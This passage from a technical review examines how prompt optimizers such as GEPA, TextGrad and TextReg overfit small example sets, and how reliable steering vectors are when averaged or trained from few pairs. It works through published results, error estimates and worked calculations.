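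The construction uses a task with a little over 120 possible questions. Every possible sample of six gets its own prompt, and the model's weights are set so that the prompt makes the model answer those six questions correctly and no others. The theorem shows that, for some model, a prompt fitted to six examples can fail on every other question. Nobody trains a language model to behave this way, and the theorem doesn't show how often such failures happen in real models.

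Prompts often work in practice even when their error bounds are useless. When Akinwande and colleagues gave their search only twenty images per class, the counting bound for CIFAR-10 rose to 167.5 per cent, but the actual error on new images was 13.8 per cent. A classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors had a worse PAC-Bayes bound than the prompts, 259.1 per cent against 63.4, but its error was only 3.8 per cent. Choosing the method with the lower bound would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one. The prompts did overfit somewhat, since their training error was 2.0 per cent, but much less than the bounds allowed.

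The bound also exceeds 1 for all of BayesPO's tasks, including Membership and a task that asks for the sum of two numbers, on which accuracy rose from 95 to 99 per cent. The bound depends on the number of examples and the length or improbability of the prompt, which were nearly the same for these two tasks.

Testing a prompt on examples that the search never used takes far fewer examples than guaranteeing the search. Once the press office has settled on a prompt, it could test it on 150 new drafts, each with an editor's verdict. According to the first row of the earlier table, that would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the prompt's true score is no more than ten points below the measured one.

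## Readable prompts rewritten on thirty examples

BayesPO scores a prompt using only probabilities, whereas many prompt optimizers also show a language model the wrong answers and have it rewrite the instruction. The rewritten prompt is readable but can be several hundred words long, which leaves room for many rules that suit only the examples used to optimize it.

### The rewriting loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer that splits its examples into a feedback set, which the rewriting model sees, and a selection set, which only serves to score prompts. It works as follows:

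1. Score the starting prompt on every selection example and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, favouring those that have the best score so far on many individual selection examples.
3. Run it on a few feedback examples. Record the model's reasoning, its answers and any comments from the scorer, such as the error message from a failed program.
4. Give the prompt and these records to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new version.
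5. Run the new version on the same few examples. If it doesn't beat the old one, discard it. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

For the press office, a comment might be "the reason comes before the news", and the model might add the rule "Never open with the reason".

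Because of step 2, a mediocre prompt stays in the pool if it is the only one that solves some difficult example. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, whereas always rewriting the current best prompt raised it only to 54.9.

The test in step 5 is a weak filter. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which applies GEPA to a program that searches for and cites sources, uses three examples at this step. If the old and new prompts each answer half of all questions correctly, independently of each other, the new one scores higher on three examples 34 per cent of the time. About a third of the rewrites that bring no improvement would therefore pass, so the protection against overfitting depends mainly on the selection set.

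### A fall from 62 to 34 per cent

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) contains the most striking report of harm. Singh re-implemented GEPA and ran it with gpt-4o-mini on GSM8K-Hard, here a set of 82 multi-step arithmetic problems, using thirty for optimization and fifty for testing. Each of five seeds had three rounds of rewriting. Singh's own method, also called MAGE, extends GEPA with a memory of earlier runs, a preference for short and safe prompts, and a scorer that adapts during the search.

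| Prompt | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 62.4 | 2.7 |
| Optimized with GEPA | 34.0 | 7.0 |
| Optimized with MAGE | 46.4 | 7.3 |
| Handwritten for mathematics | 70.0 | 2.5 |

Singh attributes the 28-point fall to overfitting. With only thirty examples, a few similar failures can dominate the feedback and push the prompt towards a narrow strategy. But an overfitted prompt should do well on the examples it was fitted to. In the one seed with published training scores, the final GEPA prompt solved only 12 of the 30 training problems, up from 10 with the starting prompt.

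The starting prompt scored 33.3 per cent on the training problems but 62.4 per cent on the test problems. If both sets were drawn at random, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about one split in a hundred. The two scores may instead come from different procedures, such as different rules for finding the final number in an answer. If so, GEPA's 34.0 per cent might be no worse than the starting prompt would have scored under the same procedure. Singh also gives the model's starting accuracy as about 33 per cent when discussing how much room there was for improvement.

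Losing the output format could also cause a drop this large. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The search added unrelated trivia and reworded the instruction on how to format the answer. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent because the model ended most responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

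Singh does not print the GEPA prompts for the arithmetic task or count the answers that the scorer could not read, so a format failure remains possible. But if the same procedure produced the training and test scores, a prompt that broke the format would also have scored badly in training, and GEPA would probably have rejected it. Running both prompts on all eighty problems with one scorer, and counting the unreadable answers, would distinguish between the explanations.

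Singh's other experiments show no comparable harm. On a set of logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts averaged 79.2 per cent, the same as the starting prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, with only twelve training problems, they averaged 71.1 per cent, compared with about 70 for the starting prompt. Some of the reported figures are also impossible. Singh notes that thirty training problems cannot give an accuracy of 41.7 per cent, and fifty logic puzzles cannot give the 79.2 per cent reported for the starting prompt in every run. The study is therefore weak evidence that GEPA overfits thirty examples.

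### GEPA's own results

Agrawal and colleagues report improvements on all six of their tasks with both models. The table gives test scores before and after optimization.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 69.0 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 51.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 → 38.6 | 47.8 → 52.7 |
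| Keeping private details out of queries (PUPA) | 80.8 → 91.9 | 78.6 → 94.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 59.3 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 64.1 |

They appear to have had many more examples than Singh. GEPA reached its best prompts after 79 to 737 runs on feedback examples, but it used most of its runs to score prompts on the selection set. The paper reports how many runs GEPA needed to match a reinforcement-learning baseline, both in total and on feedback examples alone. For three tasks, the two counts differ by close to 300, which suggests that the selection sets had about 300 examples, ten times as many as Singh used for the whole optimization.

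The models and tasks differ as well as the size of the selection set. The HotpotQA system started from a one-line instruction that only named its inputs and output, so there was a lot to add. The gains on the two mathematics tasks, which are closest to Singh's, were only 3 to 10 points.

A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts from the pool also hurt performance, despite the larger sets. It scored 28.2 on IFBench with Qwen3 8B, nearly nine points below the starting prompt.

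### The best of twenty equal prompts

Like the best of many checkpoints, the prompt with the best selection score owes part of that score to luck. To estimate how much, suppose that twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and a program scores each on thirty examples. Each score has a standard error of

σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 9.1 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winning prompt therefore scores about 67 per cent, 17 points above its true value.

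In practice, the twenty prompts share the same thirty examples. If the sample happens to be easy, all twenty scores rise together, which doesn't affect which prompt wins. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts contributes to the winner's lead. If any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected optimism becomes

1.87 σ √(1 − ρ).

The correlation depends on how often two prompts disagree. Let d be the share of examples that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. For prompts with 50 per cent accuracy, 1 − ρ = 2d, which gives the following values in percentage points:

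| Share of examples on which two prompts disagree | Correlation | Optimism, 30 examples | Optimism, 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 12.1 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

Rewrites of a single prompt probably agree on most questions, so the lower rows are more realistic. The values are averages under simple assumptions, not upper bounds like those in the previous section.

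Selection optimism inflates a prompt's score on the examples used to select it but doesn't change its score on new examples, so it can't explain a fall from 62.4 to 34.0 per cent on test problems. Noise can also make a worse prompt win, but if errors are independent, a prompt with a true accuracy of 34 per cent would beat one with 62 per cent on thirty examples only about once in a hundred comparisons.

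### Longer prompts and narrower rules

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether optimized prompts still work when the task becomes harder. They optimized prompts on three-object puzzles, which involve either working out the objects' order from clues or tracking them through a series of swaps. They then tested the prompts on puzzles with five and seven objects. Each run drew 36 training examples, three at each of twelve steps, and accepted a rewrite only if validation accuracy did not fall.

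Their main baseline was TextGrad, an optimizer in which one language model criticizes another's answers and uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt. TextGrad lengthened the prompts from 41 to 351 tokens on average. On new three-object puzzles, accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.2 per cent for ordering and from 84.5 to 89.8 per cent for swaps. On seven-object puzzles, average accuracy across both tasks and two models fell from 42.0 to 39.8 per cent.

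Fu and colleagues blame rules that fix one training example but apply to few others. In a counting task, for example, one such rule was to count tomatoes as vegetables, whereas a general rule would be to list every item before counting. Prompt length is only loosely linked to accuracy, though. On the seven-object puzzles, accuracy stayed between 42 and 43 per cent while the prompt grew to 289 tokens, and dropped only in the last three steps.

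Their method, TextReg, aims to minimize

training loss + λ × (number of tokens) × (1 − s),

where s is the average share of inputs to which the prompt's rules apply and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A prompt of 300 tokens with s = 0.4 has a penalty of 180λ, while one of 100 tokens with s = 0.9 has a penalty of only 10λ. Nobody can compute s directly, so TextReg replaces the formula with judgments by a language model:

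1. Before each rewrite, the model labels every criticism as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. It consults a list of rules from earlier steps and treats those that keep recurring as more general.
2. After the rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20 per cent, and the model judges whether the rules have become narrower.
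3. If either has happened, the next rewrite includes a request to shorten or generalize the prompt without dropping necessary corrections.

The table shows percent accuracy on the five- and seven-object puzzles, averaged over four test models and, for the optimizers, four seeds. The fixed prompt only asks the model to reason step by step.

| Method | Ordering | Swaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
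| Fixed prompt | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.3 |
| TextGrad | 48.0 | 58.5 | 53.2 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 51.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| TextGrad with eight rewrites per step | 52.5 | 63.3 | 57.9 |
| TextReg | 54.2 | 66.2 | 60.2 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt on ordering and better on swaps, so the harm depends on the task. TextReg's lead over TextGrad averages 7.0 points, but TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the rewriting model. Fu and colleagues corrected for this by letting TextGrad write eight versions at each step, with one more call to pick the best, which removed two thirds of the lead. Penalizing length alone gained only 2.3 points, so shortening the prompt probably accounts for a small part of the improvement.

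Some of the remaining lead may come from the change of model, because Qwen2.5-7B answered the puzzles during optimization and different models answered them in the test. When Llama 3 8B was tested on seven-object swaps, TextReg led TextGrad by 10.3 points. The lead was 3.2 points when Llama 3 8B also answered the puzzles during optimization.

TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad on new three-object puzzles. In a small test closer to the press office's task, the model had to write a sentence containing a given set of words, and GPT-4o judged the result. The starting prompt succeeded 87 per cent of the time, TextGrad's prompt 83 per cent and TextReg's 88 per cent.

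### Paraphrases of an optimized prompt

Editors can reword a readable prompt without changing its meaning, which allows a more natural test of edit sensitivity than replacing a token in gibberish. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, call a prompt sharp if a paraphrase can make it much worse. If L(p) is the loss of prompt p, they define the worst loss among its paraphrases as

L_S(p) = max L(p′), taken over all p′ close in meaning to p.

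The sharpness of a prompt p is L_S(p) − L(p), and a language model judges which texts are close enough to p to include. For instance, if a prompt scores 80 per cent and its three paraphrases score 79, 77 and 62, its measured sharpness is 18 points, the drop from 80 to 62.

Their optimizer, TARE, has a language model write three paraphrases of the current prompt that might do worse, and runs them on three training examples. It then gives the rewriting model the current prompt, the worst paraphrase and that paraphrase's errors. It accepts the new prompt only if the new prompt's worst paraphrase does at least as well on a validation set as the old one's. A refinement, ATARE, varies a prompt's tone freely but makes only slight changes to strict requirements such as the output format, because Wan and colleagues found that rewording those requirements caused failure most often. The GPT-5 Mini prompt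 that produced placeholders instead of answers failed in this way.

Wan and colleagues compared the optimizers on four reasoning tasks with five models. With GPT-4o as the rewriting model, TARE beat TextGrad by an average of 2.3 points and ATARE beat it by 3.6. The largest gain was on five-object swaps with Llama 3 8B, where accuracy rose from 55.5 per cent with TextGrad to 67.7 per cent with ATARE. On grade-school arithmetic with the same model, all three optimizers scored 81.8 per cent.

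These figures are for the final prompts in their original wording, so they don't measure how much accuracy drops when the prompts are paraphrased. They do suggest that training against bad paraphrases raises accuracy. But TARE also scores nine prompts on the training examples at each step, and the extra search could account for some of the gain, as it did for TextReg.

The wording of the starting prompt can affect scores even after optimization. Fu and colleagues ran TextGrad from three starting prompts with much the same meaning. On seven-object swaps with Qwen2-7B, the optimized prompts scored 33.1, 33.4 and 41.4 per cent, although seed variance may explain part of the difference.

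### Held-out selection and repeated scoring

*P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA to help train a model on hard mathematics problems, argues that a separate selection set filters out memorized answers. A prompt that only contains the answers to training problems gains nothing on 300 held-out problems, so the optimizer discards it. This works against memorization, but it cannot catch rules that fail only on problems unlike those in the selection set. TextGrad's validation puzzles, like its training puzzles, had three objects, so they could not reveal rules that fail with seven.

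A selection set protects better against overfitting if its content differs from that of the feedback set. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* groups questions by source article and assigns each group to a single set, so the 24 feedback tasks, 24 selection tasks and 500 test tasks share no topics.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) optimized prompts for gpt-4o-mini, the model Singh used, and reserved half of their 100, 200 or 300 examples for selecting prompts. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, they report that the optimized prompts averaged between 74.0 and 74.3 per cent over six tasks with 200 test questions each, slightly below the 74.5 per cent of the original prompts. No task lost more than 3 points. Holding out half the examples may have prevented a collapse like the one Singh reported, but they did not test this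 by running the optimization without held-out examples.

Even 150 validation examples did not prevent very poor runs in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared several optimizers on questions about images, with 150 training examples and three runs each. On questions about charts, OPRO, which shows the rewriting model earlier prompts and their scores, averaged 25.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 28.4, while every other method averaged at least 75 per cent. At least one OPRO run must have scored below 9 per cent, which looks more like the result of a broken answer format than a poor strategy.

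Scoring the same prompt several times on the same examples reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers. Singh's starting prompt varied by 2.7 points between runs on fifty problems. The total standard error of one run, which also includes error from the choice of problems, is about 6.9 points. Randomness between runs accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance, so averaging five runs would lower the standard error only to 6.4. Scoring the prompt once on 250 different problems would take the same number of answers and lower it to 3.1.

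The press office could give four of its eight pairs to the optimizer and keep four for selection, but a score on four pairs has a standard error of 25 points. An editor reading the final prompt could at least delete any rule that mentions boilers or libraries.

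## Steering vectors averaged from example pairs

Unlike the prompts in the previous sections, a mean-difference vector is computed without random search, so the same pairs always give the same vector. But with eight or ten pairs, using a different set can change the vector a lot. Even a vector averaged from hundreds of pairs can shift a model away from the intended behavior on many inputs.

### Layer, token and strength

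Researchers mostly test these vectors on multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40 datasets, each about one opinion, trait or tendency. In a dataset about short-sightedness, for example, the model might choose between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars in a week, and taking the ten dollars is the "matching" answer. They built and applied each vector as follows:

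1. Add the letter of the matching answer to question i, run the model, and record the activation at that letter in one layer. Do the same with the letter of the other answer.
2. Subtract the second activation from the first to get the difference dᵢ, and average the differences over all n questions to get the vector v.
3. Give the model a new question without an answer, and add αv to the activation at its last token in the same layer.
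4. Subtract the model's output score for the other letter from its score for the matching letter, and see how this margin changes with the strength α.

They chose the layer by testing every layer on validation questions. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model with 32 layers, layer 13 worked best for so many datasets that they used it for all of them. They measured the margin at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, fitted a line to the results, and used its slope as the steering effect.

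These choices also affect the quality of longer texts. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as anger and joy. They scaled every vector to length one before applying the strength. Most of the vectors in the table are the weights of a simple classifier trained to recognize the emotion from activations, and the last is a mean difference. GPT-4o judged whether each text expressed the intended emotion and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

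| Vector | Tokens recorded | Layers steered | Strength | Intended emotion (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Last | 16 and 17 | 5 | 61.5 | 3.7 |
| Classifier | All | 16 and 17 | 5 | 74.5 | 4.3 |
| Classifier | All | 16 and 17 | 3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Classifier | All | Every layer | 0.55 | 69.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean difference | All | 16 and 17 | 5 | 74.6 | 4.3 |

With the same settings, the classifier and the mean difference did equally well. Averaging the activations over all tokens added 13 points compared with using only the last token. Steering every layer made the text barely readable. A prompt with a few examples did better than any of these vectors, scoring 84.6 per cent with a fluency of 4.7.

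If the press office chose the layer and strength by testing them on a few held-out pairs, the best combination's score would be partly due to luck, just as the best prompt's score is.

### How far ten pairs determine the direction

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three seeds for the mean-difference vector in the table. Averaging uses no seed, so the spread must come from another step, such as sampling the examples or the generated text.

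A steering vector still depends on which example pairs are averaged. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measured this dependence on 36 datasets of the same kind, again with layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. He computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. For each smaller sample size, he drew 25 random subsets of those pairs and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For most datasets, the average cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

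A short calculation relates these figures to smaller samples. Let μ be the average difference over all possible pairs, and let σ² be the average squared distance of a single difference from μ. Their ratio

r = σ² / ‖μ‖²

measures how much the pairs disagree. Averaging n independent pairs divides the squared error by n, so the squared length of the resulting vector vₙ is about ‖μ‖²(1 + r/n). By the same argument, the squared length of the reference vector v_N, computed from the whole pool of N pairs, is about ‖μ‖²(1 + r/N). Because the pool contains the subset, the two vectors share some error, and their dot product is also about ‖μ‖²(1 + r/N). Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

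cos(vₙ, v_N) ≈ √[(1 + r/N) / (1 + r/n)]

With N = 500, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs requires r = 31. Most datasets had a cosine above 0.9, so r is lower for them. The lengths of the differences also suggest lower values. Braun found that a single difference was typically about twice as long as the averaged vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the single differences in a dataset have similar lengths, the square of this ratio is roughly 1 + r, so r is about 3 for the most steerable datasets and above 15 for the least steerable.

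| r | 5 pairs | 8 pairs | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 31 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The table is a hypothetical illustration. It assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one source and that their errors point in many unrelated directions, so that lengths and dot products stay close to their averages. If these assumptions hold, eight pairs are nearly enough when the pairs agree well on a behaviour, but far too few when they don't.

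### What the sampling error does to the output

A cosine of 0.5 does not necessarily mean half the effect. At small strengths, the change in the output scores is roughly proportional to the vector, as in Venkatesh and Kurapath's approximation. The error in vₙ averages out to zero over many possible samples, so a vector from ten pairs has, on average, the same effect on the scores as one from ten thousand. But with r = 31, the ten-pair vector is about twice as long as μ, and error accounts for three quarters of its squared length. The extra length does not strengthen the intended behaviour and may change the text in other ways.

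Scaling every vector to a fixed length, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues did, removes the extra length but also reduces the effect. The ten-pair vector would then have about half the effect of a perfectly estimated one at the same strength. Two studies of the same small sample could therefore report different problems, a weak effect in one and damaged text in the other, only because they scale the vector differently.

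Averaging can also overfit, even though it optimizes nothing, because each fitted pair adds its own error to the vector. A fitted pair's difference, projected onto the vector, is on average 1 + r/n times as large as a new pair's. With eight pairs, this factor is 1.4 for r = 3 and 4.9 for r = 31. At r = 31, the press office would see a clear separation between drafts and house versions in the eight fitted pairs, but most of it would disappear on the next batch.

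### Answer letters and shared instructions

For some datasets, the errors clearly do not point in many unrelated directions. Braun's table of convergence results lists an average cosine of 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.65, for the dataset ranked 34th of 36 by steerability. Independent errors in thousands of directions could not produce a spread this large at any sample size, because they would give nearly the same cosine each time. Different samples must have produced vectors pointing in very different and sometimes opposite directions.

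The answer letter probably explains much of this. The activation at "A" differs from the activation at "B" regardless of the question. dᵢ includes this difference with a plus sign when the matching answer is "A" and a minus sign when it is "B", so the difference cancels out of the average if there are equal numbers of each. But in ten pairs drawn at random, the split is seven to three or more uneven about a third of the time. At seven to three, 40% of the letter difference remains in the average. If the full difference is four times as long as μ, the remainder is 1.6 times as large as the behaviour's contribution. Choosing five pairs of each type would remove the problem without requiring more pairs.

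Results from other prompt formats support this explanation. In one format, Braun left out the answer letter and put an instruction before the question, such as to prefer immediate rewards in one version and long-term rewards in the other. He recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, which is the same in both versions. With this format, the average cosine for the dataset ranked 34th was 0.99. With only ten pairs, the cosine exceeded 0.95 for most datasets, which corresponds to an r of at most about 1.

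This is one of the few tests with fewer than twenty pairs, and the high cosine shows that the choice of questions hardly mattered. But all the pairs in a dataset used the same two instructions, so ten pairs were almost ten copies of one contrast. Instructions worded differently might have given a different vector, and Braun used only one wording per dataset. The test also compared only the vectors' directions and did not measure how well the ten-pair vectors steer.

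An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), describes small samples less favourably. It reports that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs "vary so widely" that they obscure the differences between prompt formats. This description fits the format with an answer letter, but hardly fits the one with only an instruction.

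The press office's pairs have neither letters nor instructions, but they do share properties unrelated to style. For example, the house version is always shorter. A property shared by all pairs is part of μ, so averaging does not remove it, and collecting eight hundred more pairs of the same kind would only make its estimate more precise.

### Inputs pushed the wrong way

Before 2024, most papers reported only the average effect of a vector. Tan and colleagues computed the effect for each test question and found that it varied widely in all their datasets. In several datasets, the effect was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that a positive strength made the matching answer less likely. In some of these datasets, the effects formed two clusters, one on each side of zero.

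Braun and colleagues later fitted each vector to 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions. They counted the questions whose margin fell when they added the vector at a strength of 1.

| Datasets | Share of questions pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|
| All 36, depending on the prompt format | 29–43% |
| Six most steerable, depending on the prompt format | 9.5–22.5% |
| Six least steerable | About 50% |
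| Range over individual datasets | 3–50% |

A vector unrelated to the behaviour would lower the margin about 50 per cent of the time, so on the six least steerable datasets the vectors were hardly better than random ones. These counts include very small changes, however, and a lower margin does not always change the answer. On the six most steerable datasets, the average increase in the margin was at least 2.12, enough to multiply the odds of the matching answer over the other one by about eight.

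Sampling error cannot explain most of the failures. With 250 pairs, a vector's cosine with μ should be about 0.97 even if r is 15, so the vectors were close to the best that averaging could produce. On some datasets, they still steered the model the wrong way on half the questions.

### A preference for one letter

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. They had randomly assigned the letters so that "A" and "B" were the matching answer equally often, and likewise "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, but a vector's effect still often depended on which letter or word stood for the matching answer. The vector worked better with "B" as the matching answer in one dataset and with "A" in another. This dependence explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

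A vector can have a good average effect and still push many questions the wrong way. As an invented example, suppose a vector adds 1 point to the margin in favour of the behaviour and 2 points to the score of "B" relative to "A". The margin then rises by 3 when the answer matching the behaviour is "B" and falls by 1 when it is "A". With equal numbers of each, the average effect is a gain of 1 point, even though the margin falls on half the questions. The effects would also form two clusters, as they did in some of the real datasets.

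Language models favour certain answer letters even without steering, which researchers can correct by adjusting the scores. Tan and colleagues point out that this correction doesn't remove the bias in steering, because that bias affects how far the vector moves the scores rather than where they start. Their training pairs were already balanced, so balancing doesn't remove the bias either.

For a text style, the draft's length or topic might be the equivalent of the letter. If the press office's vector shortened notices about closures and lengthened notices about budgets, the average length could look right. The office would have to check the effect on each draft to notice these opposite changes.

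### Seven formats with similar averages

Braun and colleagues tested whether better training prompts would give more reliable vectors. They built seven prompt formats from three elements: the answer letter at the end, an instruction at the start, and five worked examples before the question. They computed a separate vector for each format and dataset. Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

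Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are nearly perpendicular, but the seven formats had similar average effects and none was clearly the best. The vectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. A low cosine between two vectors therefore doesn't mean that either works badly, which limits the convergence test as a measure of reliability. Braun and colleagues ended every test question just before the answer letter and included no instruction or examples, which may have favored vectors from similar training prompts.

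The formats agreed much less on individual questions. Braun compared their effects question by question and found correlations that ranged from positive to slightly negative. Two formats could therefore have the same average effect but shift the model's answers the wrong way on different questions. D'Amour and colleagues described the same pattern in trained models that score equally on a test set but differ on particular inputs. Here the researcher's choice of format, rather than a random seed, determines which inputs fail, and the average effect gives no reason to prefer one format.

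### Signs of failure in the training pairs

Some datasets are much harder to steer than others. Braun and colleagues propose two measures for recognizing the harder ones before using the vector, both computed from the activations of the training pairs alone.

The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between each difference dᵢ and the vector v. The second is the separation of the matching and non-matching activations along the direction of v:

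d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √[(s₊² + s₋²) / 2]

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two groups after projection onto v, and s₊ and s₋ are the groups' standard deviations along v. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same means but standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

Across the 36 datasets, when either measure was high, steering tended to have larger effects and to have the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behaviour as one consistent direction. In that case, a single vector could not suit every input, even if it were averaged from many pairs.

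When n is large and the differences have similar lengths, directional agreement is about 1/√(1 + r), which is 0.5 for r = 3 and 0.25 for r = 15. So a stable vector helps least on the datasets that need the most pairs to produce one. Braun observed this pattern, with the vectors for the more steerable datasets converging faster.

Agreement between pairs was useful for comparing datasets in the format with an answer letter. But a format with higher agreement does not necessarily steer better, because the agreement can reflect something other than the behaviour. The instruction formats produced much higher agreement, even for the least steerable datasets, yet those datasets remained hard to steer.

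Separation can also mislead if we choose the direction to maximize it. Braun trained two kinds of classifier on 500 matching and 500 non-matching activations, and both separated the groups with little or no overlap, even for the least steerable datasets. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 1,000 activations, some direction will almost always separate the two groups, even if their labels are random. The separation would be informative only if measured on activations that the classifier had not seen.

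Neither measure works well on eight pairs without a correction. Each difference is part of the average it is compared with, so even eight unrelated differences of equal length would have a cosine of 0.35 with their average. The expected agreement is 0.59 for r = 3 and 0.39 for r = 31, and a small sample might not be enough to tell them apart. The cosines between one difference and another don't have this bias. Eight pairs give 28 such cosines, which should average about 1/(1 + r), or 0.25 for r = 3 and 0.03 for r = 31. If the average is near zero, the press office can conclude that its pairs have little in common.

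### Vectors under a changed prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the surrounding prompt changes. They added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either before the question or as the system message, which gives the model its general instructions. They then applied vectors fitted under one prompt to questions under another. They used both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

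Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly easy to steer under the changed one. The rank correlation between the steering effects under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, the effect was smaller under the changed prompt, particularly for Qwen. The correlation does not measure this drop, since it would be perfect even if every vector lost half its effect.

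The steering effect depended more on the dataset than on the model. Under the original prompt, steering effects across the 40 datasets had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Effects were also highly correlated in tests on the newer Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, so a behaviour that is hard to steer will not necessarily be easier to steer in a larger model.

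Tan and colleagues measured transfer separately from difficulty by dividing the effect of a transferred vector by the effect of a vector fitted under the new prompt. If the transferred vector's effect is 0.6 and the fitted vector's is 0.8, the transferred vector keeps 75 per cent of the effect. This share tended to be lower when the unsteered model's answers differed more between the two prompts, but the correlation was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. They consider even a weak link a problem, because people usually want a steering vector where the model does not already behave as they wish.

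## Steering vectors trained by gradient descent

Averaging activations produces a steering vector without testing whether it makes the model write the right text. Gradient descent can adjust the vector until it does, but the result then depends on where training starts and when it stops.

### The same loss with numbers in another place

For the press office's eight drafts aᵢ and house versions bᵢ, the two losses are

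soft prompt: L(P) = −Σᵢ log Pr(bᵢ | P, aᵢ)

steering vector: L(v) = −Σᵢ log Pr(bᵢ | aᵢ, h + v)

where h is the activation at the chosen layer. The data and the objective are the same. Training also sets the length of v, so there is no separate strength α to choose, but someone still has to pick the layer.

The vectors of a soft prompt pass through all 32 layers of the example model, and how much they influence each later token depends on that token's attention to them. A steering vector adds the same numbers to every activation it modifies, so only the layers above it can make its effect depend on the draft. A steering vector at one layer also has fewer trainable numbers, 4,096 compared with 40,960 for a ten-token soft prompt.

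The first step of training is close to averaging. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the i-th pair's loss at v = 0. One step of size η gives

v₁ = −η Σᵢ gᵢ

which has one term per pair and involves no random numbers. In later steps, pairs that the model already reproduces well contribute little, because their gradients shrink. The awkward pairs then dominate, and the vector increasingly fits whatever makes them unusual. Stopping early limits this, but the office would need held-out pairs to know when to stop.

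*COLD-Steer* (2026) gives BiPO as an example of a method that trains a constant vector over a set of examples. It argues that such training needs many labelled examples to generalize, as well as repeated passes through the data and careful tuning. The argument is plausible, but the paper also uses it to motivate its own alternative.

### What a random start leaves behind

If the vector starts at zero and all eight pairs are in a single batch, training doesn't depend on a random seed. Many implementations start from random numbers instead, and part of that start can survive training. The loss has no slope in directions that don't affect the output for any of the eight drafts, so plain gradient descent never changes the vector in those directions. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each number separately, so for Adam this is only approximately true. Two seeds can therefore reach the same loss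 with vectors that still differ in those directions, and the difference could affect the output on new drafts. If the eight pairs constrain about a hundred of the 4,096 directions, about 98 per cent of a random start's squared length lies outside them.

The harm a leftover does probably depends on its length. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that random perpendicular vectors of length one had little effect. When they added one as long as the averaged steering vector, the change in the model's next-token scores was 54 to 105 per cent as large as the change from steering.

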